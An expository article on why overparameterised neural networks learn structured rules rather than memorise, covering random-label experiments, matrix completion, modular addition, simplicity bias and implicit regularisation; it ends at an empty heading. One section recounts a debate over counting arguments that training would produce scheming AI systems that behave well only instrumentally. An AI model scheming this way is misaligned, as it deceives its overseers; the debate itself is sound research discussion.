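# Why overparameterised neural networks usually learn a simpler solution instead of memorising their training data

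## Many different networks fit the same training data

An overparameterised neural network has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Many settings of these numbers fit the data perfectly, and performance on new inputs depends on which one training finds. The network could store every training answer separately and respond to new inputs more or less at random. Large networks trained on ordinary data usually do far better, and since the mid-2010s researchers have disagreed about why training finds settings that work well on new inputs.

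### Training and the set of exact fits

A neural network is a function made of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, written together as θ, and f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x.

Training needs a measure of misfit. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the training loss is the average

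L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where ℓ grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. With squared loss, ℓ is the squared difference between the two. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient computed on a small random batch of examples, which is cheaper and makes each step noisy. Neither update refers to any input outside the training set.

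Fitting n examples exactly imposes roughly n equations on the network's parameters. If the number of parameters, p, is larger than n, the zero-loss solutions typically form a continuous surface of about p − n dimensions. Some are memorising solutions, which store each training answer separately. On new inputs, they do no better than chance, or at least much worse than the network could. Others are structured solutions, which compute the rule behind the data and so also get new inputs right.

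A network that memorises its training data is easy to construct. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can reproduce any set of answers on n inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, along a direction that keeps all n of them apart. It gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the projected points, so that the first input on the line activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. It then sets the output weights one at a time, each correcting the answer for one more example, so that the finished network acts as a lookup table.

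### The random-label experiments

Before this work, researchers usually explained good performance on new inputs in terms of capacity, meaning the flexibility of the set of functions that a learning method can return. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if a class of functions has low capacity, enough data guarantees that training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once. Large networks have far too much nominal capacity for that guarantee to be useful. The explanation could still have held if, in practice, SGD reached only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture can express.

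Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the relationship between images and labels in the training data. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with a random class that stayed fixed throughout training. They did not change the architectures or training settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The figures below come from runs without explicit regularisation, meaning that nothing was deliberately added to favour some solutions over others.

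| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 1,649,402 parameters, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, 1,387,786 parameters, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer, 1,209,866 parameters, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
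| | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. When only a fraction of the labels were randomised, the CIFAR-10 networks still fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily with that fraction, so the networks were learning the signal that remained and memorising the rest.

Explicit regularisation does not account for the difference either. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, and data augmentation, here the random cropping of images, together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised Inception V3's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, but without them it still classified 59.80% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Even with weight decay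 and dropout (random masking of units), Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels.

SGD can fit random labels, so the functions it can reach include lookup tables, and a small effective capacity cannot be the reason these networks do well on true labels. But random labels have no rule to find, so training on them never had a structured solution to choose. Memorising solutions exist for the true labels too. Suppose some extra images with random labels are added to the correctly labelled training set. A network this large can fit all of them, which makes it a zero-loss solution for the original data that performs at chance on the true labels of the extra images. Zhang and colleagues mention the same trick for linear models. Ordinary training on true labels does not end up at such a solution, although nothing in the loss rules it out. Researchers use the term implicit regularisation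 for a preference like this, which comes from the training procedure without a penalty added to the loss.

### A table with one missing entry

Nobody can write down the structured solution for photographs, but both the structured and the memorising solutions can be written down for two much smaller problems, variants of which recur throughout the literature.

The first example is a table with two rows and two columns. Three entries are known to be 1, and the fourth, x, is missing. Any value of x fits the known entries perfectly. In problems of this type, the underlying rule is that the table has low rank. A table has rank 1 when every row is a multiple of a single row, as would happen if each film rating were the product of one number for the viewer and one for the film. The determinant here is x − 1, so the table has rank 1 only when x = 1. This is the structured completion, whereas a lookup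 table leaves 0 in the gap.

Which of the two results from training depends on how the parameters produce the table. Suppose each entry is its own parameter and all four start at zero. The missing entry doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is always zero and it stays at 0. Now suppose the table is a product AB of two 2×2 matrices. This model can express the same tables, but it has eight parameters for three observations, and its zero-loss solutions form a five-dimensional surface. The missing entry now shares its row of A with the known entry to its left and its column of B with the known entry above, so fitting those two entries also changes the missing one.

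Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, trained this factorised model on somewhat larger tables with squared loss. They call the observed entries connected if one can get from any of them to any other by stepping between observed entries in the same row or column. The three known entries of the small table are connected. For connected entries, training from very small random weights consistently produced a completion of the lowest possible rank. In a 4×4 example whose lowest possible rank was three, increasing only the scale of the starting weights made training almost always end at rank four.

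### Addition modulo 31

The second problem is addition modulo 31, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 30 and keeping the remainder after division by 31, so 20 + 15 gives 4. There are 31 × 31 = 961 pairs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) held out a random 40% of them and trained a network on the other 577 or so. The network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each and about 90,000 parameters. It receives each number as a list of 31 digits, all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position, so the input doesn't show that 7 is next to 8.

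A lookup table that fits the training pairs can give any answer on each of the 384 held-out pairs. There are 31³⁸⁴ possible sets of answers, a number with 573 digits, and only one of them matches addition. Random answers would be right about 3% of the time.

This network can learn either kind of solution. When trained with ordinary gradients, weight decay and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, it fitted the training pairs first and reached 99.8% accuracy on the held-out pairs later, a delay known as grokking. Sager and colleagues also tried feedback alignment, which sends the error signal backwards through fixed random weights, and sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component. Networks trained by these rules also fitted the training pairs, but their accuracy on the held-out pairs then stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the data.

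The structured solution places the numbers on a circle. Fix a whole number k, the frequency, and write w = 2πk/31.

1. Each number becomes an angle. The number a goes to the angle wa, which the network holds as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 11.6 degrees apart, so 20 sits at 232.3 degrees and 15 at 174.2 degrees.
2. The network adds the two angles by the school identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). In the example the sum is 406.5 degrees. That is a full turn plus 46.5 degrees, and 46.5 degrees is the position of 4. The remainder after division by 31 thus comes out without any division.
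3. Every candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is a weighted sum of quantities already computed, so a single output layer can produce it. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct c.
4. The network repeats this for several frequencies and adds the scores. With k = 1 alone, the answers next to the correct one score 0.98, a thin lead. Add the scores for k = 5 and the best wrong answer gets 1.51 against 2 for the correct one.

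The answers for held-out pairs are correct because the angle for 20 is the same in every pair that contains 20. But step 2 requires multiplication, and a ReLU unit can only sum its weighted inputs and clip the result at zero. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer that solves the task, with a test loss that approaches zero as the layer widens. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for ReLU units. Each hidden unit in that network adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b, each shifted by a random phase, and clips the sum at zero. The unit's weight towards candidate c is a cosine of c shifted by the sum of the two phases. When the contributions of many units are averaged, everything cancels except a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), and the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows.

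Trained networks do compute this way. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. It relied on five frequencies. Removing those five from its computation reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. For the modulo 31 networks, Sager and colleagues fitted the trigonometric formula to the networks' scores on the training pairs. The formula alone then classified every held-out pair correctly.

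There is also more than one structured solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a variant of the circle method that still puts the numbers on a circle but uses an absolute value instead of a multiplication. Its scores carry an extra factor that depends on a − b. Explaining why networks avoid memorising therefore does not require explaining why they learn one particular algorithm.

### Four meanings of "simpler"

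The usual explanation for which solution training selects is that it favours simpler ones. "Simpler" has at least four meanings in this literature. It can mean that the weights, or the function they compute, have a small norm, which is a measure of total size. It can mean that few units are active or, for matrices, that the rank is low. It can mean that the solution has a short description, measured by the number of bits needed to write it down. The idealised form of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the solution. Finally, it can mean that the function has a large volume, so that random weights produce it comparatively often.

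Which completion of the 2×2 table has the smaller norm depends on whether the norm is taken over the table's entries or over the weights. The sum of the squared entries is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, the lookup table. The minimum sum of the squared weights in A and B is 4 when x = 1 and about 4.47 when x = 0, so by this norm the structured completion is smaller.

Reducing a table's norm and bringing it closer to a lower rank can also require opposite changes to the missing entry. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) changed the known entries to 1, 1 and 0, with the 0 diagonally opposite the gap. The usual matrix norms are then smallest when the missing entry is 0. The rank is always exactly 2, but the table gets closer to rank 1 as the missing entry grows without bound. Training does not consistently minimise either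 norm or rank. In a 3×3 example with rows (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?) and (6, ?, 5), Bai and colleagues found that training reached a completion with the lowest rank but not the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values, a standard measure of a table's size). When they hid the 6, training reached the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank.

Ranking networks by how many units they use gives yet another ordering. Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signal so that every unit in the first hidden layer received an equal share. The network still learned the circle algorithm, and its weight norm hardly changed (26.65 against 26.10), but the effective number of units in use rose from 154 to 254 out of 256, so a structured solution can evidently use nearly the whole layer. Held-out accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

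A network's description length differs from the norm of its weights because a small weight can have many digits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.1 and 0.02234. The second number is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes far longer to write than 1/10. The experiments started from networks that reproduce the probabilities of a formal grammar exactly, and an evolutionary search then modified them under different penalties. For strings of balanced brackets, the exact network takes 113 bits, and a penalty on description length kept it at 113. A penalty on squared weights produced a network of 1,140 bits, with a loss 4.2% below the true grammar's on the training strings and 10.7% above it on the test strings. Much of that growth came from added units. With the architecture fixed,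 the same penalty had a much smaller effect in the same direction, giving 408 bits and a test loss 1.2% above the true grammar's.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates a network's minimum weight norm with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It concludes that ordinary norm minimisation already strongly favours short programs. This result probably depends heavily on precision, because limiting the size of a weight limits the information in it only if the number of digits is also limited.

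Functions with shorter descriptions also seem to occupy more volume, at least roughly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites theory and experiments in which the probability that random weights compute a given function falls exponentially with the length of the function's description. Volume is harder to relate to exact rank. In the factorised 2×2 model, the weights that give exactly x = 1 form a four-dimensional slice of the five-dimensional zero-loss surface, so they have zero volume within it. We can only measure how much of the surface gives a value near 1, which depends on the distribution used to draw the weights.

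Sterkenburg and colleagues object to describing individual solutions as simple. They argue that classical theory proves a link between the simplicity of a class of functions and good performance on new data, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it. Calling a small norm "simple" therefore implies a justification that nobody has proved. The objection is strong for photographs or text. It is weaker for the two small problems, where the researcher generated the data from a known rule and can check directly which solution follows it. Even there, researchers have to say what they mean by "simple" before anyone can test whether training prefers simple solutions.

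### When the two kinds of solution really compete

With squared loss and clean data, the table with 1 in the gap and the table with 0 in the gap both have a training loss of exactly zero. Something other than the training loss must therefore explain why training reaches one solution and not the other.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss. The network gives each class a score, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. No finite scores make that probability exactly 1, so the loss never reaches zero. For addition modulo 31, if the correct answer's score is 5 points above each of its 30 rivals, the loss is about 0.18. Doubling every score lowers it to 0.0014. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss further, so the weights can keep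 growing without reaching a minimum. Both a memorising and a structured network can approach zero loss this way. For cross-entropy, a zero-loss solution therefore means a network that classifies every training example correctly and whose loss tends to zero as its scores grow, and we compare such solutions by the direction in which their weights grow. Weight decay stops this growth, but it also favours the solution that needs less weight to produce the same scores, because that solution has a lower total of loss and weight penalty.

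The structured solution may not minimise the training loss when the labels are noisy, or in generative models, which learn to produce new examples of their data. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the true rule misclassifies about a fraction q of the training set, while a lookup table misclassifies none of it.

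## The view that structured solutions fill more of parameter space

If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the data, it would almost always pick a memorising one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the example of four-digit addition, which has 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A training set of 992 problems fixes only those 992 answers, so the number of functions that fit it has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Networks trained on those 992 problems still generalise to new ones.

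Belrose and Pope set out this argument to reject it. The argument also implies that wider networks, which can express more functions, should do worse on new inputs, but in practice they do at least as well. Networks can express functions that fit the training data and fail on new inputs, as the random-label experiments showed. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by adding a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks lay close to its path through parameter space.

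The essay's main target was an argument of the same form, discussed in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, about AI systems that might behave well in training only as a means to some other end. According to this argument, many goals would lead a system to scheme and few would lead it to behave well for its own sake, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that networks always memorise. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under the essay that the overfitting argument fails because it counts functions, and that the scheming argument still holds if one counts programs or parameter settings. Belrose saw no reason to think conclusions about programs apply to neural networks.

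### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger's correction reverses the result that favoured memorisation, because many programs can compute the same function. Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long and that the computer ignores whatever follows the last instruction. If the rule behind the data takes 100 bits to write, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute the rule. If a memorising program needs 200 bits to reproduce the training answers and uses the other 800 to set its answers on new inputs, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ memorising programs. These may compute as many as 2⁸⁰⁰ different functions, while the rule is only one, but 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many programs compute the rule as memorise.

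Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use a similar example and show when it fails. Each description ends with the marker END, and anything after the marker is ignored. A random string then produces any given function that has a k-bit description with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, however long the string is. If we instead cut each valid description off at its END and draw uniformly from them, every description is equally likely, and the short ones lose their advantage because there are so few of them. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2ᵏ functions can have a description of k bits or fewer.

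The reply therefore works for neural networks only if their weights contain something like padding. Belrose and Pope distrust any argument that treats unknown possibilities as equally likely, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided up. In the comments, Belrose conceded that a correct version exists, which avoids this assumption by using the actual distribution from which training draws the starting weights.

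### From random weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Given a distribution over weights, each function f has a probability P(f), the chance that a network with weights drawn from that distribution computes f. For a classifier and a finite list of inputs, f is the list of class labels the network assigns to those inputs.

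Training data S enter by elimination. Keep only the random networks that fit S perfectly, and the probability of a function that fits becomes

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. Functions that don't fit drop to zero. The data thus leave the ratio between any two surviving functions unchanged. If the true rule has probability 10⁻⁶ and all the memorising functions together have 10⁻⁹, then 99.9% of the random networks that fit the data compute the rule, even if there are trillions of memorising functions for the one rule. This is the volume hypothesis in its simplest form.

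Many different settings of the weights can compute the same function if it leaves some hidden units unused. A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units, one output and no bias terms has 101,000 weights. If a function needs only five hidden units, the other 995 contribute nothing when their outgoing weights are zero, and their 99,500 incoming weights can then take any values. The function constrains only 1,500 weights: the 500 that enter the five working units and the 1,000 that leave the hidden layer. If each weight takes one of four values, including zero, random weights compute this function with probability at least 4⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. For a function that needs every weight set to a particular value, the probability is only about 4⁻¹⁰¹⁰⁰⁰. Both probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio matters once the network has to fit the data.

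### How fast probability falls with complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues also use a general bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The idea is that a common function has a short description. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of its weights could, in principle, rank all functions by probability and give each function f a code of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so that common functions get short codes. A function that turns up once in 1,024 draws would get a code of about ten bits. The architecture and the code together describe the function completely, so if the architecture is itself quick to describe, a function with no short description cannot be common.

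The bound would also hold for a network that produced all functions equally often, and it allows a simple function to be rare, so it does not show that networks favour simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers sampled as many as ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). By that fit, the most common function appears about once in 89 samples, compared with once in 3 × 10³⁸ if all functions were equally likely. All the common functions were simple by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how well the list of 128 outputs compresses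 by reusing earlier stretches. More probable functions could also generally be written as smaller logical formulas.

Researchers can't count functions this way for large networks, so they approximate those networks with infinitely wide ones, for which the probabilities are easier to calculate. Using this approximation, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) that functions that fit the same training set can differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and that the most probable ones made few errors on new inputs.

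A preference for simple functions still has to offset the greater number of complex ones. About 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, so the number doubles with each extra bit. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) report that the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects roughly cancel, so random networks produce functions of each complexity about equally often. If the preference were slightly weaker, with probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 512 times as likely as functions of complexity 10.

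To see how this preference affects learning, they trained networks on 100 of the 128 inputs while discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised the limit, a learner that picked at random among the remaining functions made steadily more errors on the other inputs. The error of a network with the strong preference hardly changed once the limit exceeded the true function's complexity, because the network was unlikely to learn the additional functions.

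### The guess-and-check bound

Guess and check draws random networks until one fits the training data and returns it. Suppose a random network computes the true rule with probability p, there are n training examples, and the procedure may fail with probability d. The following four steps derive a bound that shows how large p must be for guess and check to find a good solution.

1. Imagine drawing the whole sequence of networks before seeing any data. On average it takes 1/p draws to reach one that computes the true rule. That network fits any training set, so guess and check stops there at the latest.
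2. The procedure is thus choosing among roughly 1/p functions, all fixed before the data arrived.
3. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).
4. The chance that any of the 1/p functions is this bad and still fits is at most e^(−εn)/p. Setting this equal to d gives

ε ≈ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/d)) / n.

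With p at one in a million, d = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the error is about (13.8 + 3.0)/1,000, or 1.7%. The number of draws is random, and the full lemma of Buzaglo and colleagues allows for this by replacing ln(1/d) with 3 ln(2/d), which raises the error to 2.5%. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Because the error grows with the logarithm of 1/p, even a very improbable rule is learnable. At p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ten thousand examples bring the simple estimate down to 2.3%.

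For addition modulo 31, with about 577 training pairs, the bound guarantees an error of at most 5% only if p is at least about 6 × 10⁻¹². A uniform choice among all functions on the 961 pairs gives p = 31⁻⁹⁶¹, or about 10⁻¹⁴³³, which is too small for the bound to guarantee anything. The counting argument for overfitting is correct for a learner that chooses uniformly in this way.

Since p is usually unknown, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related bound that replaces it with P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training set. They estimated P(S) with the infinite-width approximation for 10,000 images sorted into two classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bound for a convolutional network was 13.4% and its actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. As they randomised more of the labels,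 P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the true error. This would explain the random-label experiments. A network that fits random labels has to compute an improbable function, because no probable function fits them, but the same network can still find the rule when the labels follow one.

All of this concerns randomly drawn parameters. Gradient descent could still end up at one of the few bad solutions, and experiments comparing it with random sampling have given different results about how closely the two match.

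### Narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues made the argument about unused units into a theorem. They suppose that a small network, the teacher, generates the labels, and that a wider network of the same depth, the student, has to learn them. Every weight takes one of Q values including zero, all equally likely, and a unit that receives zero outputs zero. If layer l has d_l units in the student and d*_l in the teacher, the probability p that a random student computes the teacher's function satisfies

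ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ (d*_l d_{l−1} + d*_l).

The sum counts the weights and offsets that the student has to get right. For each unit in the teacher, the student must set the incoming weights from all the units in its previous layer, copying some from the teacher and setting the others to zero. The remaining weights can take any value. Combining this count with the guess-and-check bound gives the number of examples that suffice.

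The student network described earlier has 1,000 hidden units, but the function needs only five. About 21,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, whereas a bound that counts every setting of the student's weights would require 1.4 million. The student has 101,000 weights, so it is heavily overparameterised at 21,000 examples. Among the students that fit the data, the share with an error above any fixed level shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

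The student's width adds more to the theorem's count of weights in deeper networks. If the student has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and the teacher has ten units in each, the student has a million weights between those layers, and the count includes about 10,000 of them. The count falls to about 2,100 if each unit also has a multiplier, as in networks with batch normalisation, because setting that multiplier to zero switches off the whole unit. The amount of redundancy, and therefore the strength of the preference, depends on how the architecture represents a function.

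The theorem makes the substantial assumption that a narrow teacher exists. A fully connected teacher with five hidden units can respond to only five directions in a space of 100 inputs. Nobody knows the teacher for photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the error of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They found that the bound would account for an error of 25% if a teacher with a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer, about 159,000 parameters in total, classified the images perfectly. The calculation is rough, because the theorem covers two classes and ImageNet has 1,000, and it doesn't establish whether such a teacher exists. They also proved a similar result for networks with continuous weights and one hidden layer, provided the training examples are some distance from the teacher's boundaries. On generic random data, that distance was so small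 that the result was no better than the one for discrete weights.

### Effective parameters

John Wentworth, another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, argued that the sound version of the counting argument relies on compression or singular learning theory. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, extends the counting of free weights to continuous weights. It measures how much of parameter space has a loss within a small ε of a given solution's, and how fast that volume shrinks as ε shrinks.

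Two weights are enough to show the difference. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², it stays below ε inside a disc of area πε. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight doesn't affect it, so the region is a strip whose area shrinks only as √ε. If the loss is (w₁w₂)², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the region is a cross around the two axes whose area shrinks roughly as √ε log(1/ε). An unused hidden unit is similar to this last case, because it contributes nothing when either its outgoing weight or all its incoming weights are zero. In general, the volume of the low-loss region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For an ordinary minimum, λ is half the number of parameters, so 2λ can be treated as the effective number of parameters at any solution.

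Bayesian sampling, which weights each setting of the parameters by how well it predicts the data, multiplies its probability by e^(−nL), where L is the training loss on n examples. Only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss nearby contribute much. The total weight of a solution is therefore about

n^(−λ) × e^(−nL).

If two solutions have zero loss, one with 20 effective parameters and the other with 40, then at 10,000 examples the one with 20 outweighs the other by a factor of 10⁴⁰, ignoring constants. Its advantage grows with more data because the region around it loses a smaller fraction of its volume as the tolerance tightens.

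The balance can change if the solutions differ in loss. Suppose the 40-parameter solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example. Its advantage from accuracy grows as e^(0.01n), while its disadvantage in volume grows only as n¹⁰. The solution with fewer parameters dominates up to about 9,100 examples, and the 40-parameter solution dominates after that.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) arrives at the same kind of weighting, in which the chance of sampling from a minimum depends on the total probability of the region around it. SGD would sample in a similar way if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. This is an idealisation, so the formula only approximates actual training.

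### Description length and the amount of data

A solution that fills a larger region of parameter space can also be described in fewer bits, because its weights can be rounded more coarsely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) turns this into a code in which the length of a solution's description is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to the solution's volume.

The minimum description length principle adds the cost of the data. In the two-part code that *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes, a sender who shares the inputs with a receiver first transmits a model and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the labels. The best model minimises the total,

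L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(labels | inputs),

where L(θ) is the length of the model's description in bits and Q_θ is the probability that the model gives to the correct labels. For addition modulo 31, listing the 577 training answers takes about 2,860 bits. A description of the rule is worth sending if it takes fewer. Random answers offer no such saving, and the list itself is then about the shortest description available.

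In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) use this principle to explain how the amount of data affects what a network learns. Suppose a classifier can recognise cows by the grass around them, a shortcut that takes 20 bits to describe plus 0.5 bits per image to correct its mistakes. A rule about the animal's shape takes 500 bits to describe plus 0.1 bits per image for corrections. The shortcut gives the shorter total for up to 1,200 images, and beyond that the shape rule does, because it saves more bits on corrections than its longer description adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that as the amount of data grew, neural networks switched between features in the same order as an optimal two-part compressor.

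In this account, more data can make a classifier less reliable, because they can justify learning a complex cue that predicts well in the training environment but fails elsewhere. Another difficulty is that the code must round a network's weights to some precision, and the choice of precision affects which model is selected. The volume-based code leaves less room for this choice by using only as much precision as the function needs.

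### Whether volume adds anything to simplicity

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* argues that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the correct answers to new inputs, which the training set does not determine. If someone replaced the correct answers to the 384 held-out pairs in addition modulo 31 with random ones, every function would keep the same volume, but the circle algorithm would now fail the test. On this view, the basic fact is that the parameter-function map favours simple functions, and solutions that generalise fill a large volume only when the true rule is simple.

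The objection is right about the order of explanation, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues likewise attribute the success of networks to simplicity bias together with structured data. But the volume hypothesis is still a substantive claim, because once the task is fixed, a definite proportion of the weight settings with zero training loss do well on new inputs, and that proportion could have turned out to be small.

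The definition of "simple" can also be circular. Belrose and Pope point out that if a simple function is one with a short description, and the code gives short descriptions to likely functions, then "simple" just means "likely". The volume-based code has this property, so by its standard every network must favour simple functions. The measurements on the seven-input network avoid this circularity because Lempel–Ziv complexity and formula size depend only on the function's outputs, so their correlation with probability is an empirical finding about networks.

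### Networks with a weaker bias

That correlation is not equally strong in all networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* cites 2024 work by Teney and colleagues, in which most random settings of a network's weights produced functions of a characteristic complexity, which was often but not always low. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias towards simple functions directly by changing the spread of the random starting weights in ten-layer networks with tanh units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. With a spread of 1, the bias was about as strong as in ReLU networks. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produced one. ReLU networks kept their bias across the same range of spreads.

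After training, both kinds of network fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly. Those with the weaker bias made far more errors on the other 64 when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also rose with the spread of the starting weights.

Large starting weights also change the path that gradient descent takes, so these results alone do not show that volume is responsible. To check, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used no training runs to predict how complex the trained functions would be. They multiplied the probability that random weights give each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the data. On the seven-input task, the prediction matched the main pattern in networks trained with a variant of SGD, for both spreads of starting weights.

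## The view that gradient descent prefers small norms and wide margins

Gradient descent can move the weights only in directions that the training examples supply. In the simplest model, this restriction alone leads it to the exact fit with the smallest weights. Much of the theory of implicit regularisation is an attempt to extend this result to neural networks. For some networks, a different norm replaces the size of the weights. For classifiers, the relevant quantity is the margin, which is how far the training examples lie on the correct side of the decision boundary, relative to the size of the weights.

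### Least squares started from zero

A linear model has one weight for each input number and outputs the weighted sum w·x. With squared loss on n examples, one step of gradient descent is

w ← w − (2η/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each step adds a multiple of each training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero stay a combination of the training inputs. Suppose training reaches an exact fit w, and w + v is another exact fit. Both give the same answers on the training inputs, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since w is a combination of the xᵢ, v is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, |w + v|² = |w|² + |v|², so every other exact fit has a larger norm than w.

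A linear model with one training example, whose input is (1, 2) and answer is 5, fits it exactly with any weights satisfying w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction (1, 2) and stops at w = (1, 2), where the squared weights sum to 5. For the fit (5, 0), they sum to 25. Gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that is at right angles to the training inputs, so it ends at the exact fit nearest the start. If it starts at (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1).

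Explicit regularisation gives the same solution. Poggio, Liao and Banburski (2020) explain in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* that one can add a penalty λ|w|² to the loss, find the minimum, and let λ shrink to zero. Gradient descent reaches that limit without the penalty.

The result depends on the update rule, though. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time. If it always picks the weight with the steepest gradient, it changes only w₂ in this example and stops at (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values instead of the smallest sum of squares.

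### Why memorising costs norm

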